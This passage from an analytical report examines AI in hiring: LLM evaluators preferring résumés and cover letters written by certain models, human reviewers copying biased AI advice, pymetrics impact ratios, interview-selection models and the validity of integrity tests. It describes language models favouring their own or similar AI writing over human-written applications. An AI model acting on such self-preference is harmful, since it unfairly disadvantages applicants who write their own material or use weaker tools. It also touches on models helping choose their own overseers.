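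The models also saw only the summaries, and a full résumé would give them more information. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested this with cover letters. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored them from 1 to 10. With the letter alone, the model whose letters were most favoured gained 0.45 points on average. When the scoring model could also see the CV, the largest average advantage was 0.12 points, and the strongest preference of any model for its own letters was 0.22. Claude Haiku 4.5 had essentially no such preference. By comparison, scores for strong and moderate candidates differed by 2.25 points when the models saw only their CVs.

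A small advantage can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, strong candidates used a small free model and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, and about two of every 25 strong candidates lost their places because of the difference between the models. About two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model. Pagan and colleagues explained nearly all the differences between the writing models by measurable features such as readability and closeness to the advert, so a model need not recognise its own writing to favour it. Their experiment included no human-written letters, so it does not measure the disadvantage to applicants who write their own.

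Xu and his co-authors simulated the disadvantage for candidates who write their own résumé summaries. For each of 24 occupations, they ran 30 rounds in which five candidates appeared twice, once with their own summary and once with the model's, and the model chose four of the ten résumés. The model-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantage in business jobs such as sales and accounting. The 60% figure means that they took between 2.5 and 3.5 of the four places, depending on how "more likely" is defined, instead of the two expected if the model had no preference.

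The researchers also tried two ways to reduce self-preference. Telling the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written a résumé lowered it from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% in LLaMA-3.3-70B and from 72% to 60% in DeepSeek-V3. Letting each model vote alongside two much smaller ones lowered it more, to 30%, 23% and 29% respectively.

The voting result is not enough to show better judgment, because adding two voters who flip coins would halve any preference. The large model's choice would win only three-quarters of the time. This would cut GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 41%, but it would equally halve a justified preference for a stronger candidate. An employer would need to check that the three models together still pick better candidates, which small models often struggle to do.

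### How a writing style could take over

Xu and his co-authors warn of a "lock-in" effect, in which a dominant model's style spreads through the applicant pool. Suppose 20% of applicants use the same model as the employers, and each is 1.6 times as likely to be shortlisted as an equally good applicant who doesn't. They will make up 29% of the shortlist. If each year's applicants copy the model choices of the previous year's shortlist, that share will rise to 39% in the second year and 51% in the third.

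The employer might then train its own model on the people it hired. The new model would learn to reward the favoured phrases even if the employer no longer used the old model. This would combine an adversarial loop with a model loop.

Nobody has yet observed the whole cycle. The advantage would disappear once everyone used the same model, since the style would no longer distinguish anyone. Until then, people who write their own résumés or can only use a weaker tool would be at a disadvantage. Self-preference could matter in a different way if models help choose the people who oversee them. That possibility belongs in the discussion of deference.

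### Whether human reviewers correct the model

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch a model's mistakes. Wilson, Sim and their co-authors tested whether people do this, using 528 online participants, most of whom were not experienced recruiters. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates. Two candidates were white, two were equally qualified men from one other racial group, and one was clearly unqualified. In some tasks, participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or completely biased.

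| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Chance of choosing more white candidates than others |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% |
| Always favour white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% |
| Always favour the other group | 9% |

A participant who chose a white majority still had to include one candidate from the other group, so the 90% figure implies that each white candidate had a 95% chance of selection and each of the others had about a 55% chance. This gives an impact ratio of 0.58, compared with almost 1 without AI advice.

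The advice influenced even people who considered it poor. For high-status jobs, they were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates when the AI always recommended the other group. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting task meant to reveal automatic associations, in this case between race and status. This seemed to make them select candidates who went against the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

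The experiment shows that human reviewers can reproduce almost all of the bias in an AI's advice, but its design made the advice unusually easy to follow. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the four qualified ones were equally good, so participants lost nothing by accepting its choice. Reviewers might resist more if the AI recommended a visibly worse candidate.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya, 2026) found a more encouraging result on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters' candidate lists were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and fairer still when the recruiters deliberated more. Reviewers may therefore help most when they have time to form their own opinion, unlike the manager in the ICO's case study who only glances at candidates with a red rating.

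### What invented applicants leave out

Tan and colleagues caution that the gaps they found measure how vulnerable models are to obvious cultural clues, and do not estimate discrimination in real hiring. Real clues may be subtler, and real applicants choose where to apply, whereas none of the candidates in the cover-letter experiment had applied for the job the researchers assigned to them. An employer may also combine the model with fixed rules, a different cut-off or a recruiter who reads the whole application, any of which could enlarge or remove a gap.

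Giving invented applicants equal qualifications makes a fair comparison possible, but it prevents these experiments from testing who would do the job better. The applicants never start work, so there is no job performance to check the model's scores against and no outcome to train the next model on. Records of real applicants can provide some of this information, at least for the people employers hired.

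These audits directly test only one of the two conditions for proxy learning. They show that a model can often infer a hidden trait from ordinary details. The other condition is that the employer's labels favor people with that trait, which varies by employer. A model trained on one employer's staff could learn a preference that no general model has. To find such a preference, researchers would need the employer's ratings of its staff, including people whose managers disliked them.

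## Records from hiring systems in use

Hiring records show how real people fared, unlike audits with invented applicants, and sometimes what happened after an employer chose them. Bommasani and colleagues studied one vendor's models at 156 employers. Li, Raymond and Bergman ran different models on several years of applications to a single company to see which applicants each would have selected for interviews. Cowgill ran an experiment in which a coin toss decided whether a model's output could override the decisions of a company's recruiters.

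### What the pymetrics models learned

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from pymetrics, which screens job applicants using games. About 3.4 million people submitted these applications for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential company information but could not veto their findings.

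Each model compared 50 or more of a client's current employees with random people in the vendor's database, so its training data included nobody labelled as doing the job badly. Suppose 60% of a bank's analysts play the games cautiously, compared with 40% of people in general, because the bank's interviewers have always liked cautious candidates. The model will score cautious applicants higher even if bold analysts do equally good or slightly better work, because it never compares good analysts with bad ones. The employee examples also exclude people who have left the bank, whatever their reasons.

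The same design can produce a racial gap without any biased decision, as may have happened with sex at Amazon. If most of the chosen analysts are white and most people in the database are not, anything about gameplay that differs by race will help the model distinguish the analysts from the people in the database.

### Impact ratios for each job

Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of black applicants. The lowest rate was 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported a similarly reassuring result.

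But US guidance applies the test to each job separately, and combining results across jobs can hide large gaps. Here is an invented example with two jobs.

| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for black applicants |
| Warehouse worker | 50 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 0.77 for white applicants |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 0.95 for black applicants |

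The combined ratio looks fine, although a black applicant who wants to be an analyst has a much lower chance than a white one.

When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 136 of the 772 with enough data had a ratio below 0.8 for black applicants and a gap that was statistically significant by the usual test. Because some gaps will appear significant by chance across so many tests, the researchers applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of flagged positions. This left 82 positions, or 10.6%. The corrected figure was 5.3% for Asian applicants and under 1% for Hispanic and white applicants. Gaps by sex were rare, with 17 positions flagged for women and one for men.

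The 82 positions received 26% of all applications from black applicants. This may be partly because a gap of a given size is easier to establish statistically when more people apply. If black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of their applications would have received a recommendation.

About 60% of applicants did not give their race. The researchers expect that they undercounted the harm, because their totals leave out some affected applicants and they could not test some positions where too few applicants disclosed their race. But if people who disclose their race play differently from those who don't, the estimated share of positions with a gap could be too high or too low.

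The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove group differences from every model it builds. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how the company developed its models, so they can't say why this failed at some positions. One possible reason is that a constraint only guarantees equal treatment in the sample used to check it. If the black and white people who apply for a job differ from those in that sample, the model may pass them at unequal rates.

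The records also don't show how the same applicants would have fared with recruiters, the comparison Cowgill considers relevant. Bommasani and colleagues mention an experiment with invented applicants in which Kline and colleagues found discrimination against distinctively black names at 7% of positions. That figure measures something different, because the invented applicants had comparable qualifications and the pymetrics applicants may not have. A low impact ratio at a pymetrics position could reflect an unfair model, real differences in suitability, or both.

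### Rejection by several employers

Bommasani and colleagues also counted how often the models rejected someone for every position the person applied to. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because each position received 2,404 applications on average, and a manager was unlikely to consider applicants the model had not recommended. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them.

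Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people. Far more people, 35,712, applied to four positions, and 10% of them were rejected from all four. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, the average across positions, only about 3% would have been rejected from all four. The researchers used a more careful baseline that accounts for each position's own rejection rate, and the actual share of people rejected everywhere was above it for every number of applications they examined.

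Sometimes the cause was that two companies used the same model. The researchers found 42 models used by more than one employer, though few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same data. Employers using pymetrics shared an applicant's game results, which stayed valid for 330 days. Someone who played badly because they were tired would therefore be assessed on those results by every pymetrics employer they applied to during that period.

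But rejections would also cluster if some applicants were weaker than others, since even independent recruiters would all turn down someone who couldn't do the job. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. They suggest that the excess may still be distinctive of centralised screening, because they found none in the data from Kline and colleagues' experiment, where the rate at which every employer ignored an applicant closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

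This comparison is not very informative. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to appeal about equally to each employer, so there were no generally weak applicants for every employer to reject. We would therefore expect the results to look independent whether or not the employers shared a vendor. The pymetrics records show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from the shared vendor.

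A simulation shows more directly how the models limit an applicant's options. The researchers had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But 84% of the people in the records had applied for only one job. The researchers then drew models at random from those that each applicant might plausibly have encountered, based on where similar people had applied. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent. Even a recommended applicant only advances to a recruiter.

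*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether a shared algorithm must lead to rejection by every employer. It considers firms that take turns hiring the best candidate still available. If three firms rank five candidates identically and each hires one, they hire the top three in order. The third candidate is passed over twice but still gets a job. Two candidates remain without a job, the same number as if the firms had ranked them differently.

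The argument works for rankings, but pymetrics recommendations depended on a fixed cut-off. An applicant who scores 0.45 stays below it even if stronger candidates find jobs elsewhere. An employer that runs out of recommended applicants might lower the cut-off, but one with thousands of applications has little reason to.

### Two ways for a model to choose interviewees

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) uses 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on their written applications, and about 10% of interviews led to a hire. The researchers built two models from the 2016 and 2017 applications, then tested which applicants each model would have selected for interview between January 2018 and April 2019, given the same number of interview places as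 the recruiters.

The ordinary supervised model predicted how likely the company was to hire each applicant if it interviewed them, and chose the applicants with the highest predictions. It was a form of logistic regression that drops unhelpful features, trained only on people the company had interviewed. After every 100 applicants, the researchers added new outcomes to the training data and refitted the model. It was not especially accurate: given one interviewee the company had hired and one it hadn't, it ranked the hired one higher 64% of the time.

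The exploring model started from the same predictions but added a bonus for applicants who were unlike the people in its data:

score = predicted chance of a hire + 1.96 × bonus

Calculating the bonus requires matrix algebra when there are many features. With only one yes/no feature, it is an applicant's distance from the average divided by √(n × p × (1 − p)), where n is the number of past cases and p is the share with the feature. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had a theatre degree, so p is 0.05, and the model predicts a 10% chance of a hire for everyone. The square root is 6.9. An applicant with a theatre degree is 0.95 from the average, so her bonus is about 0.14 and her score is 0.10 + 1.96 × 0.14, or 0.37. An applicant without one is 0.05 from the average and scores 0.11.

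The bonus shrinks as the company learns. After 100 more interviews with theatre graduates, it adds about 0.15 to the score instead of 0.27. If few of them turn out to be worth hiring, their predicted chance also falls, and the model stops choosing them. The main versions of both models included race and sex as features, but nobody instructed either model to increase diversity.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Hired, as a share of interviewees |
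|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |
| Exploring model without race, ethnicity or sex | 14% | Slightly below 27% |
| Supervised model with a racial quota | 19% | About 10% |

Both main models chose people the company was much more likely to hire, but the supervised model cut the share of black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. It raised the share of women from 34% to 41%, while the exploring model raised it to 38%.

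The supervised model had little evidence about black and Hispanic applicants. The company hired roughly 300 people, about 0.6% of those who applied in 2016 and 2017, and under 5% of all its hires were black or Hispanic. The training data therefore probably contained no more than about 15 successful black or Hispanic applicants. Retraining after every 100 applicants didn't solve this, because the model rarely selected applicants from these groups.

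About 13.3% of applicants in the test period were black or Hispanic. As a group, their impact ratio relative to all other applicants was about 0.68 under the recruiters and would have been 0.29 under the supervised model. The exploring model would have interviewed black and Hispanic applicants at about twice the rate of others, giving the others an impact ratio of 0.48. An employer that adopted exploration could therefore fail the four-fifths test for applicants who are not black or Hispanic.

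Removing race, ethnicity and sex from the exploring model raised the share of Asian interviewees from 43% to 63% and lowered the share of white interviewees from 33% to 23%. Most applicants were Asian, so a model that included race rated Asian applicants as less unusual and gave them a smaller bonus. Without race in the model, their education and work history made them stand out more. Removing a protected trait can therefore change who benefits from exploration as well as what the model predicts.

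The quota version kept the supervised predictions, but its selections had to match the racial mix of each batch of 100 applicants. This usually meant choosing one black or Hispanic applicant per batch, even when the batch had several strong ones or none. The exploring model could choose none from one batch and several from the next.

### Estimating outcomes that nobody recorded

The 10% in the table comes from actual interviews, but the other figures have to be estimates because the models chose many people whom the recruiters had rejected. Li and colleagues dealt with these selective labels in three ways.

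They used only people the company had interviewed. To get a comparable score for the recruiters, they trained another model to imitate the recruiters' choices. They then looked at interviewees whom either the supervised model or the recruiter-like model, but not both, ranked in the top half. The company had hired 16.7% of those ranked there only by the supervised model and 7.5% of those ranked there only by the recruiter-like model. The exploring model did about as well as the supervised one. This comparison uses only real outcomes, but it leaves out everyone the recruiters had rejected, and recruiters may be best at rejecting hopeless applicants.

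The researchers next estimated outcomes for rejected applicants from those of interviewees with similar recorded qualifications. Suppose recruiters interviewed ten of 100 applicants with similar degrees and experience, and the company hired three. If a model would have selected all 100, the researchers would estimate 30 hires. The 32% and 27% figures come from this method. The estimates would be wrong if recruiters chose interviewees for good reasons that the data don't contain. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely because the recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond the same standardised information.

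The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more generous than others, which made it possible to test whether recruiters could spot hidden talent. If they could, the few applicants chosen by strict recruiters should have done better in interviews than those chosen by generous ones. They did no better, and possibly slightly worse.

The third estimate uses the same lottery and covers borderline applicants who got an interview only because they were assigned a generous recruiter. The company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploring model and 6.3% of those with low scores. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps are in the expected direction but small compared with their margins of error, so this test alone is weak evidence that the models choose better candidates. It does support the finding on diversity, since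 Black and Hispanic people made up 4.5% of the borderline applicants whom the supervised model scored highly and 13.9% of those it gave low scores.

### Better at predicting the company's own choice

"Quality" in these results means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted it. After a first interview, candidates met the people they would probably work under, and the hiring team graded the candidates on technical skills, communication and cultural fit before voting. If the team preferred people like themselves, a model that predicted its votes would count that preference as quality. Li and colleagues recognise this and interpret their results as a test of whether a model can help the company get more of what it already wants.

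Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training period had a performance rating, so there was very little data on how people did after they were hired. In a regression on 180 employees, those whom the recruiter-like model favoured were *less* likely to get the top rating. The two models' scores were mostly positively related to ratings and promotions, but several of these relationships were too weak to distinguish from zero. So there is no sign that recruiters were accepting lower interview success to find people who would do better in the job. However, the employees in this analysis had all passed the company's interviews, and performance ratings can be as biased as votes.

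The replay also limited what the models could learn. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. Neither model showed any clear sign of learning during the 16 months. The researchers therefore simulated a change in which black applicants steadily improved until the company would have hired every one it interviewed. The exploring model learned of the change quickly. The supervised model took longer because it had selected so few black applicants at first.

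### A coin toss between the model and the recruiters

Cowgill's experiment avoids much of this estimation because the company interviewed people its recruiters would have rejected. According to Cowgill's 2020 draft, the company was hiring software engineers and had built its model from four years of applications. The model used over a million features, mostly counts of words and two-word phrases in résumés, to predict who would get an offer. Its designers did not distinguish between applicants who had failed an interview and those who had never had one.

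About 40,000 people applied during the experiment. The model selected roughly 800 whose predicted chance of an offer was at least 10%. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and recruiters decided whether to interview the other half. Interviewers didn't know about the experiment or who had chosen each candidate, so they couldn't deliberately rate the model's candidates higher or lower.

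Recruiters chose to interview about half of the people left to them. The automatic invitations raised the interview rate by another 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining 20% had already withdrawn. The extra 30% are the people the model wanted and the recruiters would have turned down. Their pass rate is

pass rate = (difference in offer rates between the two halves) / (difference in interview rates)

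With 400 people in each half, there would have been about 120 extra interviews. Cowgill reports a pass rate of 37%, which implies around 44 extra offers. The company didn't have a fixed number of jobs to fill and made an offer to anyone who passed, so these people were not taking places from others.

Cowgill reports that candidates whom the model chose but the recruiters had rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview than candidates whom both had chosen. Some of the rates needed to interpret this figure are blank in the draft. The candidates whom both had chosen passed about 32% of the time if the 14% is a relative difference, or about 23% if it is in percentage points. The recruiters had evidently rejected many people who could pass, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only about 120 extra interviews.

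The candidates recruiters had rejected also did well after the interview. About 87% accepted their offers, and they were less likely to mention a competing offer when negotiating their pay. As employees, they added and deleted more lines of code per day, an overall advantage of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Lines of code are a crude measure of an engineer's work, but unlike a supervisor's rating, they don't depend on whether anyone likes the engineer. Colleagues also reviewed each contribution, and the company did not reward volume.

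Candidates gained most if they came from less prestigious universities, had unusual qualifications, or lacked an employee referral or previous experience. The model also increased the hiring of women and racial minorities. Interviewers rated the candidates it chose about the same as the recruiters' candidates for general aptitude, but higher for leadership and cultural fit, which people often assume only a human can judge.

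Cowgill attributes these gains to recruiters' inconsistency. The benefit was largest for candidates whom recruiters usually rejected but occasionally let through, as the theory predicts. This result appears in the introduction of the 2020 draft, but the section on noise is an empty heading, so the explanation has less support than the pass rates do. The experiment also supported Cowgill's warning against inferring harm from a model's weights, since a feature's weight often had the opposite sign to the model's effect on people with that feature.

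In the half with automatic interviews, the company also told recruiters that the model had chosen a candidate and asked whether they agreed. Excluding candidates who had withdrawn, they agreed about 85% of the time. Recruiters who judged similar candidates without knowing the model's choice picked 60%. The recruiters' own ratings somewhat predicted who would pass, but had no predictive power once the analysis included the model's score. Deferring to the model improved the company's choices here, but the volunteers in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased advice almost as readily.

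### Why the pool narrowed in one company and widened in the other

Both companies' models were better than the recruiters at finding people who would pass the company's own interviews. But Li and colleagues' supervised model would have interviewed fewer black and Hispanic applicants, while Cowgill's increased the hiring of minorities. The labels don't explain this difference. Cowgill's company counted everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure, a method that theory suggests is more dangerous and that Li and colleagues deliberately avoided.

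The design of the studies explains at least part of the difference. Cowgill's experiment could only add interviews, because the company never used the model to take one away. Some of the people added were bound to be unlike the recruiters' usual choices. Li and colleagues gave each model a fixed number of places, so everyone it added displaced someone else. If Cowgill's company had used the model for all the decisions, some unconventional candidates whom recruiters liked would have lost their interviews, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

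The companies may also have differed in how inconsistent their recruiters were, or in how many successful minority candidates their records contained, but two companies aren't enough to tell. Still, an employer can't infer from a better hire rate that its model is finding talent more widely. At Li and colleagues' company, the model with the highest estimated hire rate also selected the fewest black and Hispanic applicants for interviews.

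A newer field experiment, *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tracked applicants' later success in the job market and found that an AI assessment predicted it substantially better than human recruiters did. Success in the wider market still reflects employers' decisions, but one company's particular preferences would influence it less.

### Character, and what happens over many years

None of the three teams measured whether a model selected people for deference. The pymetrics games were supposed to capture traits such as trust and altruism, but Bommasani and colleagues analysed recommendations by race and sex and did not report which traits the models rewarded. Cowgill's interviewers rated cultural fit from 1 to 5, but we can't tell from a high rating whether a candidate agreed with everything the interviewer said, or had worked in a similar team and asked good questions about the job.

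The studies also do not show a complete feedback loop. Cowgill tested one model for about a year. Li and colleagues retrained theirs repeatedly, but only in a replay, where its choices could not affect who applied, who joined the company or who conducted the next interviews. The pymetrics records cover four years, long enough for someone recommended in 2019 to have become one of the 50 employees used to build a later model. Bommasani and colleagues did not check whether this happened. Doing so would require each client's list of chosen employees and their hiring dates.

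## What employers record when they call someone trusted

What a model of "trusted" employees would learn depends on how employees get that label. An employer might rely on a clean disciplinary record, an integrity test, a manager's rating or an official clearance, and quite different people can meet each of these standards.

Even ordinary measures of success can conflict. Van Rijn mentions a 1967 study that built one biodata key to predict supervisors' ratings and another to predict how long people stayed. Each key predicted its own outcome, with validities of .32 and .50, but people who scored well on either key tended to do worse on the other outcome.

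### Theft that somebody noticed

Rosenbaum (1975), in *Can We Predict Employee Theft*, used weighted application blanks at a supermarket chain and a mass merchandiser to identify staff at high risk of stealing. Rosenbaum proposed hiring applicants with bad scores and supervising them more closely, rather than rejecting them.

This creates an outcome loop, even though it sounds kinder than a rejection, because the extra surveillance makes the key look more accurate than it is.

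Theft records count only the people who were caught, so they are a poor label even if managers watch everyone equally. *The Relationship Between Characteristics of Job Applicants and Admissions of Employee Theft* (Wahrer, 1987) cites four earlier studies in which between 28% and 76% of employees admitted stealing from work, far more than most employers catch.

Suppose 300 of a chain's 1,000 employees steal, half of them carelessly and half carefully. If the chain catches 10% of the careless thieves and 2% of the careful ones, its records will show 15 careless thieves and three careful ones. The 982 people with clean records will include 282 thieves, or 29%.

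Now suppose someone invents a test that identifies all 300 thieves and nobody else. Its validity coefficient against the chain's records would be

(0.018 − 0.30 × 0.018) / √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.018 × 0.982) ≈ 0.21

where 0.30 is the share of employees who steal and 0.018 the share who are caught. A worse test that identified only the 150 careless thieves would have a coefficient of 0.26. An employer that chose between the two tests by their validity would therefore pick the one that misses every careful thief.

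A clean record also depends on the workplace. Hollinger and Clark, in *Deterrence in the Workplace*, asked employees in three industries about their own thefts and found that the thefts they reported were related to how certain and severe they thought punishment would be. Some people with clean records may therefore be honest only while they expect someone to check. If an employer responds to a clean record by giving them the keys and checking less often, it removes their reason to be honest.

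Managers' beliefs about thieves affect the records too, since they influence who gets watched. Wahrer quotes a security writer's 1960 list of warning signs that includes heavy drinkers and rule violators, but also long-term employees, "model executives" and overly attentive workers. A manager could use the list to justify watching anyone, and Wahrer considered it virtually worthless because nearly everyone on a payroll would match something on it.

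According to some accounts, Rosenbaum's key counted a Detroit address against the applicant. That detail is unconfirmed, but such an item could get into a theft key and act as a proxy for race. In a hypothetical shop, 60% of the employees who live in the city are black, compared with 10% of those who live in the suburbs. Regardless of race or address, 30% of employees steal, but store detectives catch 9% of black thieves and 3% of white ones. About 2.0% of the city employees will then have a recorded theft, compared with 1.1% of the suburban ones. A key built from these records would give city addresses a bad score even though people from the city steal no more than anyone else.

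### Theft that people admit

Asking people what they have stolen avoids relying on who gets caught. Wahrer used interviews with 599 job applicants whose prospective employers had sent them for a polygraph (lie detector) test. Before switching on the machine, the examiner went through the test questions with the applicant, including some about past thefts from employers. Most of the admissions came from this conversation. Admissions were more common among applicants of certain ages and among those who had used drugs.

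Wahrer acknowledged that applicants might hide thefts for fear of losing the job, but did not expect this to harm the accuracy of the data. That seems too optimistic, at least if an employer uses the admissions as labels. If two applicants have each stolen £50 and only one admits it, the employer would label that one "thief" and the other "honest". A model trained on these labels would partly learn which kinds of people confess.

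The threat of a polygraph may have persuaded some people to confess who would otherwise have kept quiet. But it would have worked best on those who believed the machine could detect a lie, and believing that doesn't make someone honest.

### What integrity tests ask

Integrity tests are questionnaires that employers use to identify applicants who are likely to steal or cause other trouble. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992), a report for a US defence centre that studied personnel security, cites a count of 43 such tests in use in the United States.

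"Overt" tests ask directly about attitudes to dishonesty, for instance whether a cashier who takes a small sum should lose their job. Some also ask applicants what they have stolen. "Personality-based" tests hide their purpose and ask about traits such as reliability, adjustment and sociability. Their publishers say they measure many different things, including work ethic, moral reasoning, hostility and long-term commitment to a job. Ones and colleagues suspected that they all mainly measure conscientiousness, or how dependable, careful and responsible someone is.

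The outcomes used to check the tests are just as broad. Researchers call them counterproductive behaviours, which include theft, lateness, absence, violence, drug use, property damage and rule-breaking. Disciplinary actions and supervisors' ratings of how disruptive someone is also count. Ones and colleagues separately analysed studies that tested applicants and later measured their behaviour using evidence other than their own admissions. In those studies, the tests predicted this broad range of disruptive behaviour better than they predicted theft.

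Most of this behaviour, such as coming to work drunk, has nothing to do with standing up to a boss. But if the finance director starts disciplinary proceedings against the auditor from the earlier example for refusing his instruction, her record will look much like that of an employee who ignored a reasonable request. The validity figures for integrity tests don't show how often this happens, or whether people like her get worse scores.

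### The dispute over how well the tests work

Ones and colleagues combined 665 validity coefficients based on 576,464 data points. They estimated an average validity of .34 for job performance and .47 for counterproductive behaviour. The 1993 journal version, *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, reports a main estimate of .41 for predicting supervisors' ratings.

The correlations observed in the studies averaged just over .2, and two statistical corrections raised the estimate to .34. Ones and colleagues first corrected for unreliable measures of performance. They took the reliability of those measures to be .54 on average (it would be 1 if repeated measurements of a person always agreed) and divided the observed correlation by the square root of .54, which gives about .28. They then corrected for range restriction, which brings the estimate to .34.

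These corrections are standard, and they make sense if an employer wants to know how well a test predicts true performance in a full pool of applicants. But the first corrects only for random error. If two supervisors both prefer agreeable staff, their ratings will agree more closely, and the correction will treat their shared preference as part of true performance.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) revisited the question in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* because of concerns about weak methods and the large amount of unpublished data from companies that sold the tests. They used 104 studies that met professional standards for validating a test and got much lower estimates than earlier research had.

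| Outcome | Ones and colleagues | Van Iddekinge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .34 | .15 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, all measures | .47 | .32 |
| – according to the employee | | .42 |
| – according to other people | | .11 |
| – according to employer's records | | .15 |
| Training performance | | .16 |
| Turnover | | .09 |

The columns are not fully comparable because the figures in the second are not corrected for range restriction. But Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that an approximate correction would raise the figure for job performance only from .15 to .18.

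The difference matters to an employer. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a person who scores in the top half has a 61% chance of performing in the top half when the validity is .34 and a 55% chance when it is .15, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The two teams disagreed mainly about which studies to count. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt objected in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that the new analysis covered only part of the available data and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge and his co-authors answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their criteria. The companies that sold the tests, which also had a stake in the result, emphasised in *Test Publishers' Perspective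 on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"* (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) that the new analysis had still found a meaningful link with counterproductive behaviour, and they blamed its more cautious conclusions on its limited scope.

Van Iddekinge and colleagues' strongest evidence for caution is the gap between studies by test publishers, which found a validity of .27 for job performance, and studies by other researchers, which found .12. Ones and colleagues had looked for a similar problem and found almost no difference between published and unpublished studies, but that comparison doesn't separate test publishers from independent researchers, because both publish some studies and can leave others unpublished. Test publishers may have had better data or tested more suitable jobs, so the gap doesn't prove that they hid bad results. Still, an employer reading a sales brochure should probably expect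 a validity closer to .12 than to .41.

For a trust score, the three figures for counterproductive behaviour matter most. The tests seem to work well when employees report their own misconduct and poorly when anyone else reports it. One explanation is that records are bad, as in the example where a perfect test had a validity of only .21. Ones and colleagues had predicted lower correlations with records for this reason, and suggested that dishonesty might be especially hard to detect in complex jobs. Another explanation is that the same person answers both the test and the questions about misconduct. Someone who admits to lax attitudes on the test is probably also more willing to admit to taking stock home, so the two answers will agree even if people who stay silent steal just as much.

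Both explanations are plausible, and the correlations alone can't show how much each contributes. Records from a smaller study have the same limitation. *Validity of an Honesty Test in Predicting Theft Among Convenience Store Employees* found that an honesty test, which 111 employees took when they applied for their jobs, predicted only "detectable" theft.

If integrity tests mainly rewarded people for pleasing their supervisors, we would expect them to predict supervisors' ratings much better than they predict output. Ones and colleagues estimated a validity of .35 for ratings and .28 for production records. The gap is in that direction but small, and the production figure rests on only ten coefficients and 2,210 people. This is little evidence that the tests measure deference, although output is a poor check in jobs where honesty matters most, such as auditing, because nobody can count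 honest reports the way a factory counts parts.

### Ratings for the file and ratings for researchers

Most employers have no integrity test scores for their existing staff, but nearly all have managers' opinions of them. Those opinions depend partly on what they will be used for. Van Rijn describes a study in which Gandy and Mann compared supervisors' ratings given for the employer's own administrative purposes with ratings given confidentially for research. The correlation between the two sets was only .40, so each could account for 16% of the variation in the other.

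Gandy and colleagues thought the administrative ratings gave too much credit for previous experience and too little for academic achievement. They thought the confidential ratings were probably well worth the extra effort. A model trained on an employer's files would learn from the administrative ratings.

Some of the disagreement must be ordinary inconsistency, since supervisors don't give identical ratings twice even under the same conditions. But a supervisor writing an appraisal for the file also has to think about pay, the employee's reaction and how the rating will look to senior managers. These concerns have little to do with how well the employee works.

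### Speaking up for a policy and against it

The most direct evidence on deference comes from research on "voice", organisational psychologists' term for speaking up at work. *Challenging voice* means speaking up to change a policy or practice, and *supportive voice* means speaking up to defend one. *The risks and rewards of speaking up* (Burris, 2012) compared how superiors responded to the two.

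Burris first collected data from 281 pairs of restaurant managers and their supervisors, each pair at a different restaurant. Managers who used more supportive voice got better performance ratings, and those who used more challenging voice got worse ones.

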